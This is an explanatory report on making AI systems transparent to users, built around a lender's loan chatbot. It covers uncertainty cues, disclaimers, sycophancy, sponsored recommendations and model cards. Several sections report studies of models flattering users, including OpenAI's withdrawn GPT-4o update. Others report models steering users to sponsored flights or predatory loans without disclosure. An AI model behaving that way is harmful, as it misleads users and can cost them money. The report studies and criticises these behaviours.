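The chatbot should not add "I'm not sure" to every answer. If it began all 400 answers in the lender's check that way, and applicants reacted as people did in the 2024 experiment, they would reject nearly all of the 138 wrong answers but also nearly all of the 262 right ones. More likely, they would stop noticing the phrase after a few weeks.

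### Unfamiliar inputs and the effect of disclosing limitations

A model can be confident about a case unlike anything in its training data, so some systems show a separate figure for how familiar the input is. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used such a figure with an AI that checks photographs of skin lesions for melanoma, a type of skin cancer. The "reliability score" compares how the model processes a new image, layer by layer, with how it processed similar training images. One photograph got a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 and a reliability score of only 11.

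The researchers wanted to know whether the way they introduced the AI would help people trust it to the right degree. They recruited 418 people in the United Kingdom and gave them one of five introductions:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the AI was confident
- two examples in which it was unconfident
- one example of each
- one example of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can change the prediction a lot although the lesion is the same

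Each person then rated 15 predictions from 0 to 100 on how much they trusted each one, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was likely to be. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and the AI's real performance, which they calculated in six ways.

Only the disclosure of limitations reliably affected calibration, and only in the case-by-case ratings. In a questionnaire at the end, participants' overall trust in the system did not differ between introductions once the researchers controlled for factors such as general readiness to trust AI.

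"Reliably" overstates the effect, because people who saw the demonstration differed from those who saw no examples in only three of the six comparisons for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. They did not differ from people who saw the same mix of examples without the demonstration, so it is unclear how much the disclosure itself contributed. The demonstration also didn't make people more wary. Average trust was 73 out of 100 with the demonstration and 67 with no examples.

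Which of the five sets of 15 cases people saw accounted for 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Part of that difference comes from how the researchers measured calibration. If everyone had rated their trust in every prediction at 70, calibration would still have been worse for a set in which the AI did badly. In the trust ratings themselves, the set accounted for 6% of the variation and the introduction for 5%.

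The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. Participants never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. Because everyone saw the reliability score, the experiment can't show whether a warning about unfamiliar inputs helps.

### Refusing to answer

Refusing to answer avoids giving the applicant a wrong answer, but the chatbot has to refuse the questions it would get wrong. If the lender's chatbot refused whenever it was only 50% sure, it would hold back 40 wrong answers and 40 right ones. It would still give 98 wrong answers, including 50 marked as 90% sure.

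Models often refuse for reasons other than doubt. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, most refusals were on questions about the exact wording of well-known books, and most of those were over copyright. Claude models hardly ever refused and gave low percentages instead. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite research in which training models to reason made them worse at declining questions that have no answer.

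It is safer for the lender to write the rule itself. Its software could refer self-employed applicants to a loan officer whenever they ask how much they could borrow. The lender would then lose the 60 in every 100 answers that the system gets right. Under the decision rule that Vafa and colleagues used, a 60% chance of being right justifies answering only if a wrong answer does at most 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. An applicant who applies for the wrong amount gets a second refusal, so the lender should send these questions to loan officers if it has enough of them.

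Some evidence suggests that people heed an admission of ignorance. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research relevant to chatbots that speak for an organisation. They report that people have changed their behaviour in response to cues such as an explicit statement that no data exist, but they think these chatbots are unlikely to make such a statement unprompted.

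### Standing notices

A general warning about possible errors is among the easiest measures to deploy, but Blanchard and colleagues found that it had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment they describe, showing medical students the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no significant difference to how far they followed its diagnostic advice.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) report a more favourable result in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They had 400 people answer two law school admission questions and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Some people saw a standing disclaimer, some saw highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and some got advice that implied an answer without stating it. These measures reduced reliance on bad advice but generally reduced reliance on good advice too. Only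 the disclaimer helped people choose better between their own answer and the AI's, and only on the law school questions. Participants saw it on just four questions, so the experiment gives little evidence about how well a disclaimer works on customers who have seen it a hundred times.

A disclaimer may raise trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a survey of 52 people, one participant commented that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it. The survey's ratings are less useful because people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.1 out of 5 even for texts that had no disclaimer, and at most 3.4 for texts that had one.

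### Telling users where the system fails

The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that users are unlikely to learn from experience where a system fails unless they find out when it is wrong. Even then, they may learn how often it fails but not where. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI that got 10%, 30% or 50% of its diagrams wrong. People used it less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy diagrams didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

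One way to tell users where an AI fails is to show them a behaviour description, a short statement of how it performs on a particular kind of input, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested such statements on 225 people, who had to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's suggestions, and some also saw a behaviour description whenever an item belonged to one of two groups on which the AI usually failed.

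On reviews and birds, people with the AI and the descriptions did better than people working alone. They didn't do significantly better overall than people who had the AI without descriptions. On satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate, neither kind of help made a difference.

For one pair of woodpecker species, people who saw only the AI's suggestions followed its mistakes, and the descriptions prevented that. But the descriptions didn't help people judge the fake reviews they flagged, perhaps because people who knew that the AI was probably wrong still couldn't tell whether to overrule it. Unexpectedly, much of the overall gain came from items without a description, on which people relied more on the AI. A warning about one kind of case may therefore reassure people about all the others, so the lender must be sure that the system is reliable in those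 cases.

**Teaching users beforehand.** In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues turned such descriptions into lessons. Their software searched for groups of cases in which people relied on an AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group, such as uncongested highways at night. In each lesson, a person judged an example, found out whether they and the AI were right, and then read the rule and accuracy figures for that group.

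The lessons helped people detect traffic lights in blurred photographs. Accuracy was 77.2% among people who had the AI but no lessons and 82.6% among those who had taken the lessons. Adding a recommendation beside each photograph lowered accuracy to 79.9%.

On multiple-choice exam questions, the lessons had no effect. Accuracy was 75.0% without them and 74.4% with them. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. The AI was much better than people working alone, who got 52.8% right, so there was less to gain from knowing when to ignore it. Its explanations also often included a statement that it couldn't answer, so people could see when to doubt it. In both tasks, everyone had already read a card with the AI's overall accuracy and other basic facts, so the experiment measured what lessons add to such a card.

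Both experiments are from 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated either with a current chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues' 2026 review still relies on Cabrera and colleagues' experiment for its view that descriptions of specific failures are promising. It found no study comparing warnings about error-prone subjects with warnings about safer ones, so the lender would have to run that comparison itself.

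### A bad notice and a good one

The lender's legal department might propose this notice for the bottom of the chat window:

> Our AI assistant may make mistakes. Its answers are for general information only and are not financial advice. We accept no liability for decisions based on them.

The notice is true, but it doesn't help an applicant judge which answers are more doubtful or check any of them. It mainly protects the lender, and perhaps not very well. Blanchard and colleagues note that a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading information even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

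Suppose the loan officers can't take every question from self-employed applicants, and the lender finds that most of the wrong answers used an outdated income. It could show those applicants this notice directly above the chatbot's answer:

> You told us you are self-employed. This answer uses the income on your last tax return. When we checked 100 answers like this one, 40 were wrong. Before you reapply, call 555-0142 and ask a loan officer to run your application again with your latest accounts.

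This notice is specific to one kind of case, so salaried applicants never see it and don't get used to it. It gives the error rate, in line with Microsoft's advice that designers help users understand how often a system may make mistakes. It also includes the next step, which the applicant needs because she can't correct the figure herself. Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions be actionable, simple and limited to failures that are common or serious, since people start to ignore alerts that appear constantly.

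The lender can test both notices the same way it tested explanations. A good notice should lead self-employed applicants to call before acting on an answer, without leading salaried applicants to reject more correct answers. Meanwhile, the lender should ask self-employed applicants for their latest accounts on the application form. Once that reduces the errors, "40 were wrong" will be out of date, and the lender will have to check another 100 answers and update the notice.

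## Telling users what the system is for and whose interests it serves

An applicant could know exactly how often the lender's chatbot is wrong and still misjudge what it is for. Suppose the lender turns her down and she then mentions that she owes $9,000 on two other loans. The chatbot recommends the lender's own consolidation loan, which would replace both debts with a single one secured on her car, and says truthfully that this "could more than halve your monthly payments." She takes this for advice from someone who has considered her situation, but the chatbot is only following the marketing team's instructions.

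Users infer a system's purpose from how it talks, so it can misstate that purpose without a single false sentence.

| What the company trains or instructs the system to increase | What users may think it is for | A true sentence that supports their belief |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Honest judgement | "Waiting until you have two years in your job is a reasonable idea." |
| Time spent | Company | "You can talk to me whenever you like." |
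| Sales | Impartial advice | "This could more than halve your monthly payments." |

### From approval to agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they need correcting. The usual explanation is that people who rate replies prefer agreement, training rewards what they prefer, and users then take the agreement as confirmation that they were right.

The evidence for the first step is mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, scored how agreeable the replies were in three public collections of human ratings. Paid crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own questions, and 1.5 points in a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse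 values. Much of this preference was harmless because the users' claims were correct. But when Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about morals or personal conflicts, the gap was 23.4 points. In the five-country collection, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims. A company that trains on its own users' votes probably gets data more like Chatbot Arena's.

Training can then strengthen the preference. Companies often use a second AI to grade replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with graders that rewarded values such as empathy and supportiveness, and it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than versions whose graders played those values down. The researchers had picked the values most likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

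Placing a profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models. The lender's software does something similar when it pastes in parts of an applicant's file, although the file reveals less about her opinions than those profiles did.

Users often don't recognise when an AI is simply agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in its experiments frequently described an AI that merely echoed their views as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies as about equally objective, according to Fortune (2026). When the chatbot tells the refused applicant that her plan to wait is sensible, she may likewise think it has checked the plan against the lender's rules.

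### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

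OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

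OpenAI's tests before the release didn't stop it. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the users' verdict, which it later called the wrong decision. Users' approval couldn't expose the problem because the model had become too good at winning their approval.

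OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the goals the company wanted it to have. A user who had read the rules would therefore have believed something false about the model, even though OpenAI had written them sincerely.

### Sycophancy in 2026 and its effect on users

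Chatbots remain sycophantic, and the rate depends on whether people use them through consumer apps or through the interfaces that developers use to build products. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested four models both ways, using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had judged the poster at fault, a reply counted as sycophantic if it validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's framing. In a separate test, the models read both sides of a conflict, and their replies counted as sycophantic if they told both parties that they weren't at fault.

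| Model | Sycophantic replies, consumer app | Sycophantic replies, developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

These figures overstate the problem, because softened criticism is sometimes politeness. The test that uses both sides of a conflict is stricter, and in it DeepSeek sided with both parties 82.3% of the time through the developer interface but 43.0% in its app. Klem and Peters couldn't establish what caused the differences, but the instructions that companies add to their apps may be one cause. The lender therefore can't assume that a published rate applies to its own chatbot, which customer service has instructed to be kind.

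Sycophancy affects what people think of their own behaviour. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people whose AI endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

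That experiment had no group without an AI, so it can't show whether people would do better without one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included such a group. Its 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning, then made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices that were closer together if they had used the chatbot than if they hadn't. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the paper, 82% had predicted the reverse.

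The two experiments are compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a more sycophantic chatbot, and people's choices converged less with it than with the ordinary one. The ordinary chatbot gave people useful facts, and they seem to have made some allowance for its bias. People who used AI less than weekly moved less from their initial leanings. A chatbot that only agrees with the refused applicant that she should wait doesn't help her in this way, because it gives her no fact that could change her mind.

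### Promotion beside and inside answers

Advertising gives a chatbot's owner another purpose that users may not see. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and had extended them to several other countries by August. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company labels the ads as sponsored and separates them visually from the answers. It also says the ads don't influence what the answers contain, which users can't check for themselves.

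Promotion inside the answer is harder to notice. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 23 models act as a travel company's booking assistant and suggested in the instructions that they favour airlines that paid the company commission. Eighteen of them recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. Claude 4.5 Opus did so only 28% of the time, but it usually didn't disclose the sponsorship. In a test with harmful services, GPT-5.1 recommended predatory loans in 71% of cases. The lender's marketing team used the same method, a line in the instructions.

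In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how far such instructions change what people choose. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book, after software had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants also named the books they thought were promoted. The last column gives the share of those books that really were promoted, averaged across participants, with anyone who noticed no promotion scoring zero.

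| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

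Switching from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference to people's choices until the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. It then praised the sponsored books, but its caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them predicted people's choices better than the praise did. An applicant would find this kind of influence especially hard to spot, because she would have to notice how little the chatbot had told her about keeping her current loans.

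### Human-like manner and untested uses

A chatbot's name and tone can suggest that it has feelings or professional duties. Cursor's support bot answered customers as "Sam", which gave them reason to think a person had looked into their problem. If the lender called its chatbot "Emma, your lending adviser" and had it write "I know how stressful this is", applicants might expect it to sympathize with them and to have an adviser's duty to put their interests first.

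Tone may still matter less than content. In another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 804 people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the reply agreed with them strongly affected both. Each person read only one reply, and none claimed a professional title, so the experiment is weak evidence about companions that people talk to for months or chatbots that call themselves advisers.

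People also use general assistants for purposes that nobody has tested. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which hadn't been a primary focus. The chat window looks the same whatever people ask about, so it doesn't show them which uses have been tested.

Good performance on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to performance in such uses. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models in 48,540 simulated conversations on matters such as health, relationships and money. The models behaved as experts wanted in 68.7% of the tests for helpful behaviour, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for harm. The simulated users pressured the models, so the harms would probably be rarer in ordinary conversations. The lender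 has tested whether its chatbot explains refusals correctly, but an applicant may ask it whether to stop paying another creditor.

### What disclosure achieves

The most direct remedy is for companies to state what their systems are trained to do. Search Engine Land reported that OpenAI promised not to optimise for time spent or revenue at the expense of users' experience. Such a promise helps outsiders hold a company to account, but users can't check whether the company keeps it. The GPT-4o update also showed that a company can depart from its own aims without realising it. There seems to be no experiment on whether users judge answers better once they know what a company trained its model to maximise.

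The closest evidence comes from Salvi and colleagues, who warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and also labelled those books. The share of people who chose a sponsored book fell by 5.7 points, with a margin of error of about 7, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to a fall of about 12 points. Either way, most of the chatbot's influence remained. The researchers suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't see the chatbot's arguments as sales talk.

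Participants' later choices support this. They could keep their book or take a dollar, and they chose again after the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in every group whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, including the group that had seen the warning and labels throughout. Books are cheap, so people might take a warning about a loan more seriously. Other evidence is scarce. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares advertisements in chatbot answers with and without labels, notes that there is little systematic research on the effects of disclosure.

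Telling people that they are talking to an AI changes their opinion of it more than its effect on them. Cheng and colleagues showed 801 people a reply and told them that either a person or an AI had written it. People trusted the reply less and thought it was worse when they believed an AI had written it, but a reply that agreed with them affected their judgement of the conflict about equally in both cases. The label therefore doesn't protect anyone from flattery or a sales pitch. The lender should still identify its chatbot as an AI, as some laws require, because a customer who knows that no employee wrote a reply has reason to confirm it with one.

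There is even less evidence that it helps to state the chatbot's role and limits, for example "I can explain our decisions but can't advise you on your debts". Such a statement may fail, as the general warning about ChatGPT's mistakes did with medical students. The lender can make the limit more effective by enforcing it with software that passes every question about other debts to a trained person, so that applicants don't have to remember what the chatbot isn't for.

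Users can also protect themselves, at least from promotion. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request for a table reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But this only helps users who know to ask, so a company could instead show everyone a table by default.

### Changing what the system does

OpenAI first responded to the sycophantic update by changing ChatGPT's instructions, which it says reduced much of the harm before it restored the older model. It then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and committed to blocking releases over bad behaviour even when users' ratings are good. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend improving the ratings themselves by recruiting more representative raters and checking that the data don't reward agreement with false claims.

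A lender can't retrain a model it licenses, but it can change the model's instructions. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, told GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement and to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the model's accuracy was 81.9% with these instructions and 59.6% without them.

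When discussing policy or getting help with writing emails, nearly 400 participants rated the more accurate version less respectful, satisfying and trustworthy than the ordinary one. It also didn't measurably improve their emails. Versions that Naveed and Fain told to be more sycophantic got no better ratings than the ordinary one, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found extra sycophancy less useful and less enjoyable. Users seem to want roughly as much agreement as they already get. A company that trains for approval therefore has little reason to make its chatbot more sycophantic and a reason not to make it less so.

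### A disclosure for the consolidation loan

The applicant's two loans charge 18% interest and have three years left. The lender offers her 12% over seven years, so both the interest rate and the monthly payment would fall. But she would pay for more than twice as long, and the total would rise by $1,632. The lender could show her this above the chatbot's recommendation:

> You are talking to an AI that works for us, not to a financial adviser. We told it to suggest our consolidation loan, and we make money if you take it. It hasn't compared our loan with other companies' loans. If you keep your current loans, you will pay $325 a month for 3 years, or $11,713 in total. If you take our loan, you will pay $159 a month for 7 years, or $13,345 in total, and if you stop paying, we can take your car. Before you decide, you may want to talk to a nonprofit credit counsellor, who doesn't sell loans.

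Ordinary software should calculate the figures and insert the text, because a language model might get the numbers wrong or soften the wording. The table is probably the most useful part, because she can check the recommendation against it.

The disclosure leaves several problems unsolved. She may read it and follow the recommendation anyway, as most people did in the book experiment. The chatbot can go on presenting her current loans as a burden in its next message, without the table. If she writes that consolidating seems responsible, the chatbot may agree because of how the AI company trained it, and the lender can't disclose a tendency it hasn't measured. She could even trust the rest of the conversation more because the lender was frank about the commission.

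### Whether disclosure shifts the burden to users

A critic could object that the lender should delete the chatbot's instruction to push a loan, rather than disclose it and rely on the applicant to protect herself. She would have to notice the disclosure, understand it, work out how far to discount the advice and find better advice elsewhere, all while short of money.

The book experiment supports the critic. Adding labels and a warning to the persuasive chatbot lowered the share of people who chose sponsored books by about 6 points. The share was 34 points lower with a chatbot that had no instruction to persuade, and its users didn't need to be especially vigilant. Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators may need to separate recommendations from commercial objectives and have independent auditors inspect chatbots' instructions. Cheng and colleagues want developers to train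 for people's long-term welfare as well as immediate satisfaction, but doubt that market forces alone will lead them to do so.

But changing the objective can't replace disclosure entirely. Even without the instruction, the lender would still be selling loans, and its chatbot would have information only about the lender's products. A deployer also can't remove every tendency that a developer's training has left in a model. Conlon and Schwardmann's results also suggest that people can adjust for a bias they expect, which is a reason to tell them about biases they don't expect.

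The lender should therefore delete the instruction, keep the table and shorten the disclosure, whose second sentence can become "We make money if you take our loan." The lender's software could let the chatbot mention the consolidation loan only when the loan would lower the applicant's total cost. If she can't manage $325 a month, the more expensive loan might still be better for her than missing payments, and the chatbot should refer her to a credit counsellor instead of deciding. The lender can then rerun old conversations to check that the chatbot no longer recommends the loan to people whose total cost it would raise.

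## Writing and maintaining documentation of limits and intended uses

The lender didn't build or test the scoring model, so it relies on the software firm's documentation to learn that the model works worse for self-employed applicants.

| Document | What it describes | Who writes it | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The data behind a model | Whoever collected the data | Developers choosing data |
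| Model card | One model's purpose, test results and limits | The model's developer | Deployers, other developers, auditors |
| System card | A whole product, including its instructions and safeguards | The company that offers the product | Deployers, researchers, regulators |
| Instructions for use | What a deployer should do and avoid | The developer | The deployer's staff |

### Origins and current practice

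In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record called a model card. Outside researchers had found that commercial face recognition systems had disproportionately high error rates for darker-skinned women, and buyers could not have learned this from the documentation. The card therefore includes test results for separate groups and for combinations of groups. It also has a section on out-of-scope uses, modelled on the warning labels on food and toys. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model would also read its card and use it to seek remedies.

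Datasheets are named after the documents that come with every electronic component. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lists questions for a dataset's creators about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. One is whether a sample is representative of the larger group. The paper recommends reading all the questions before collecting any data. If the software firm had done so, it might have noticed how few self-employed borrowers its data included while it could still look for more.

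A product needs more documentation than a model card when the same model can behave differently depending on the system around it. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one language model released in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

System cards have also become far longer than the original model cards. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* puts the system card for those models at more than 200 pages and treats that length as normal. OpenAI published a shorter *Safety overview* alongside the full system card for GPT-6 Astra. Despite their length, most system cards concentrate on the model and omit things like access controls, logging and data retention, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025).

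The lender's chatbot needs its own system card because the AI company's documents can't include the lender's details, such as the marketing team's instruction that the chatbot recommend a loan, or which parts of an applicant's file the software pastes in.

Instructions for use turn findings into directions, as a manual does for any other product. Some laws require developers to supply them.

### A card for the scoring model

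*Getting Started with Model Cards* describes an earlier card for a model that predicts credit defaults. The lender's software firm could write this one:

| Scoring model | Version 3.2, 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Person responsible | M. Reyes, head of model testing, 555-0178 |
| Intended use | Helping trained loan officers estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay an unsecured personal loan of $2,000 to $25,000 over one to five years |
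| Excluded uses | Judging whether an applicant can afford a loan; setting interest rates; business loans; refusing self-employed applicants on the score alone |
| Test data | 10,000 loans that three lenders granted in 2019 and 2020, none of them used in training. The data include nobody whom those lenders refused. |
| Measure | The model is right if it would have approved a borrower who repaid or refused one who defaulted, with a limit of 20%. |
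| Results | Right for 92% of all borrowers, 93% of salaried borrowers and 71% of self-employed borrowers |
| Known failures | The model would have refused 28% of self-employed borrowers who repaid. Only 40 self-employed borrowers had loans over $10,000, too few to report separately. |
| Next review | March 2027, or earlier if anything above changes |

Suppose the firm's first draft had given only one result, "92% right on 10,000 cases". That is true, but a lender reading it would not suspect a problem with the 400 self-employed borrowers. They make up only 4% of the test, so they hardly affect the average:

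0.96 × 92.9% + 0.04 × 71% = 92%.

Even if the model had been wrong about every self-employed borrower, it would still have been right for 89% of borrowers overall. A lender with more self-employed customers would get worse results than the draft suggests. If they made up 20% of its applicants, the model would be right for about 88.5% of applicants. Chance can't explain the gap between the groups, because the 71% accuracy for self-employed borrowers has a margin of error of only about 4 percentage points. The firm doesn't report a figure for the 40 self-employed borrowers with larger loans because the margin would be about 14 points.

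Accuracy also combines two kinds of error that matter to different people. The full results separate them:

| | Borrowers | Repaid, but the model would have refused them | Defaulted, but the model would have approved them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 9,600 | 338 of 8,448 (4%) | 346 of 1,152 (30%) |
| Self-employed | 400 | 95 of 340 (28%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |

A self-employed borrower who would repay is seven times as likely to be refused as a salaried one. The lender should also compare the model with simply approving everyone. Approving all 400 self-employed borrowers would have been right for the 340 who repaid, or 85%, which beats the model's 71%. The model would have prevented 39 defaults in this group but turned away 95 good customers, so it is worth using only if a default costs the lender more than 2.4 times as much as losing a good customer. A default may well cost that much, but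 the lender can't work out from "92% right" whether the model is worth using for this group.

### From the card to a sentence for applicants

The lender now has to turn the card into something its loan officers will use. Its first attempt is:

> Don't refuse a self-employed applicant on the score alone. Ask for the latest accounts and have a senior officer decide.

This is easy to follow, but it omits the size of the problem, the number of people in the test and, most seriously, the direction of the errors. An officer who reads that self-employed applicants need special review may conclude that they are riskier than their scores suggest and become stricter with them. The card supports the opposite conclusion, so the lender should add: "The model refuses too many self-employed people who would repay."

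A refused applicant needs something shorter still:

> Our scoring system wrongly refuses self-employed people more often than others, so please call 555-0142 and ask a loan officer to review your application.

She now knows what to do, but not how common such mistakes are or how the firm found them. The lender could add that of the 134 self-employed borrowers whom the model would have refused, 95 repaid. But she might take this to mean she has a 71% chance of getting the loan. Those borrowers had all passed another lender's checks, and she may not have. Explaining that would take another sentence or two, so the lender is better off leaving the figure out. It can put the card's version number on the notice instead, so that an adviser or regulator can look up the rest.

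A separate text for lay readers can still be too hard for them to read, which has long been a problem in medicine. Prescription medicines in the United States can come with one text for prescribers and another for patients. *PlainPairs* (2026) measured the reading level of 7,182 patient guides against a target of eighth grade (about age 13). It found that 72% were too difficult by one common formula and 99% by another.

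Another approach is to produce both versions from one record. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a display of AI test results that has a summary mode, which everyone sees first, and a research mode with details such as differences in how testers ran the model. Because both modes use the same data, a correction to the record appears in both. The lender could likewise store each known failure once, along with its instruction and its sentence for applicants.

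### How completely developers fill in the documents

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards and found that most models with substantial downloads had one, though the cards varied in how informative they were. The researchers also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that this correlated moderately with increased downloads. That gives developers a reason to write cards, but more downloads don't show that people used the models more appropriately.

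By 2025, about 67% of all models on the site had a card, and half of the cards had about 238 words or fewer, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed 100 cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, its performance measures and the computing power it needs. About 60% covered excluded uses, and only about 20% covered interpretability, or how people can understand the model's workings. Information about usage appeared under 97 different section names, so someone searching for a heading such as "Out-of-scope uses" could miss it.

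Of the 500 most-downloaded models with publicly available weights in January 2026, 498 had a model card, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. But only 376 had any safety-specific fields, and 106 referred to an acceptable-use policy. Many safety sections offered general disclaimers, such as "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests or the failures developers had seen.

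Among these 500 models, those with more downloads did not have more safety documentation. But Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, found that popular models had longer cards in a sample of 66,909. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues compared the word counts of the most popular tenth and the bottom 80%, whereas Chae and colleagues counted terms related to safety and governance, and only in the cards of the very most popular models.

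All these reviews measure what a card covers and in how much detail, but not whether it is true, so they would have counted the software firm's first draft as covering performance.

Mamirov and colleagues blame the gaps mainly on incentives. Documentation is mostly voluntary, takes staff time and can reveal information to competitors. The people who know the needed details also work in different teams.

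### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The lender also needs documents from the company that developed its chatbot's language model. The best-known measure of such companies' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores them on 100 indicators, from their training data to their models' effects on society. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

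The fall overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. The researchers changed the indicators for the first time in 2025, replacing or tightening many of them. They also scored four companies for the first time, and those four averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, and the fall would have been roughly half as large. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, so the researchers had to gather public information on six companies themselves.

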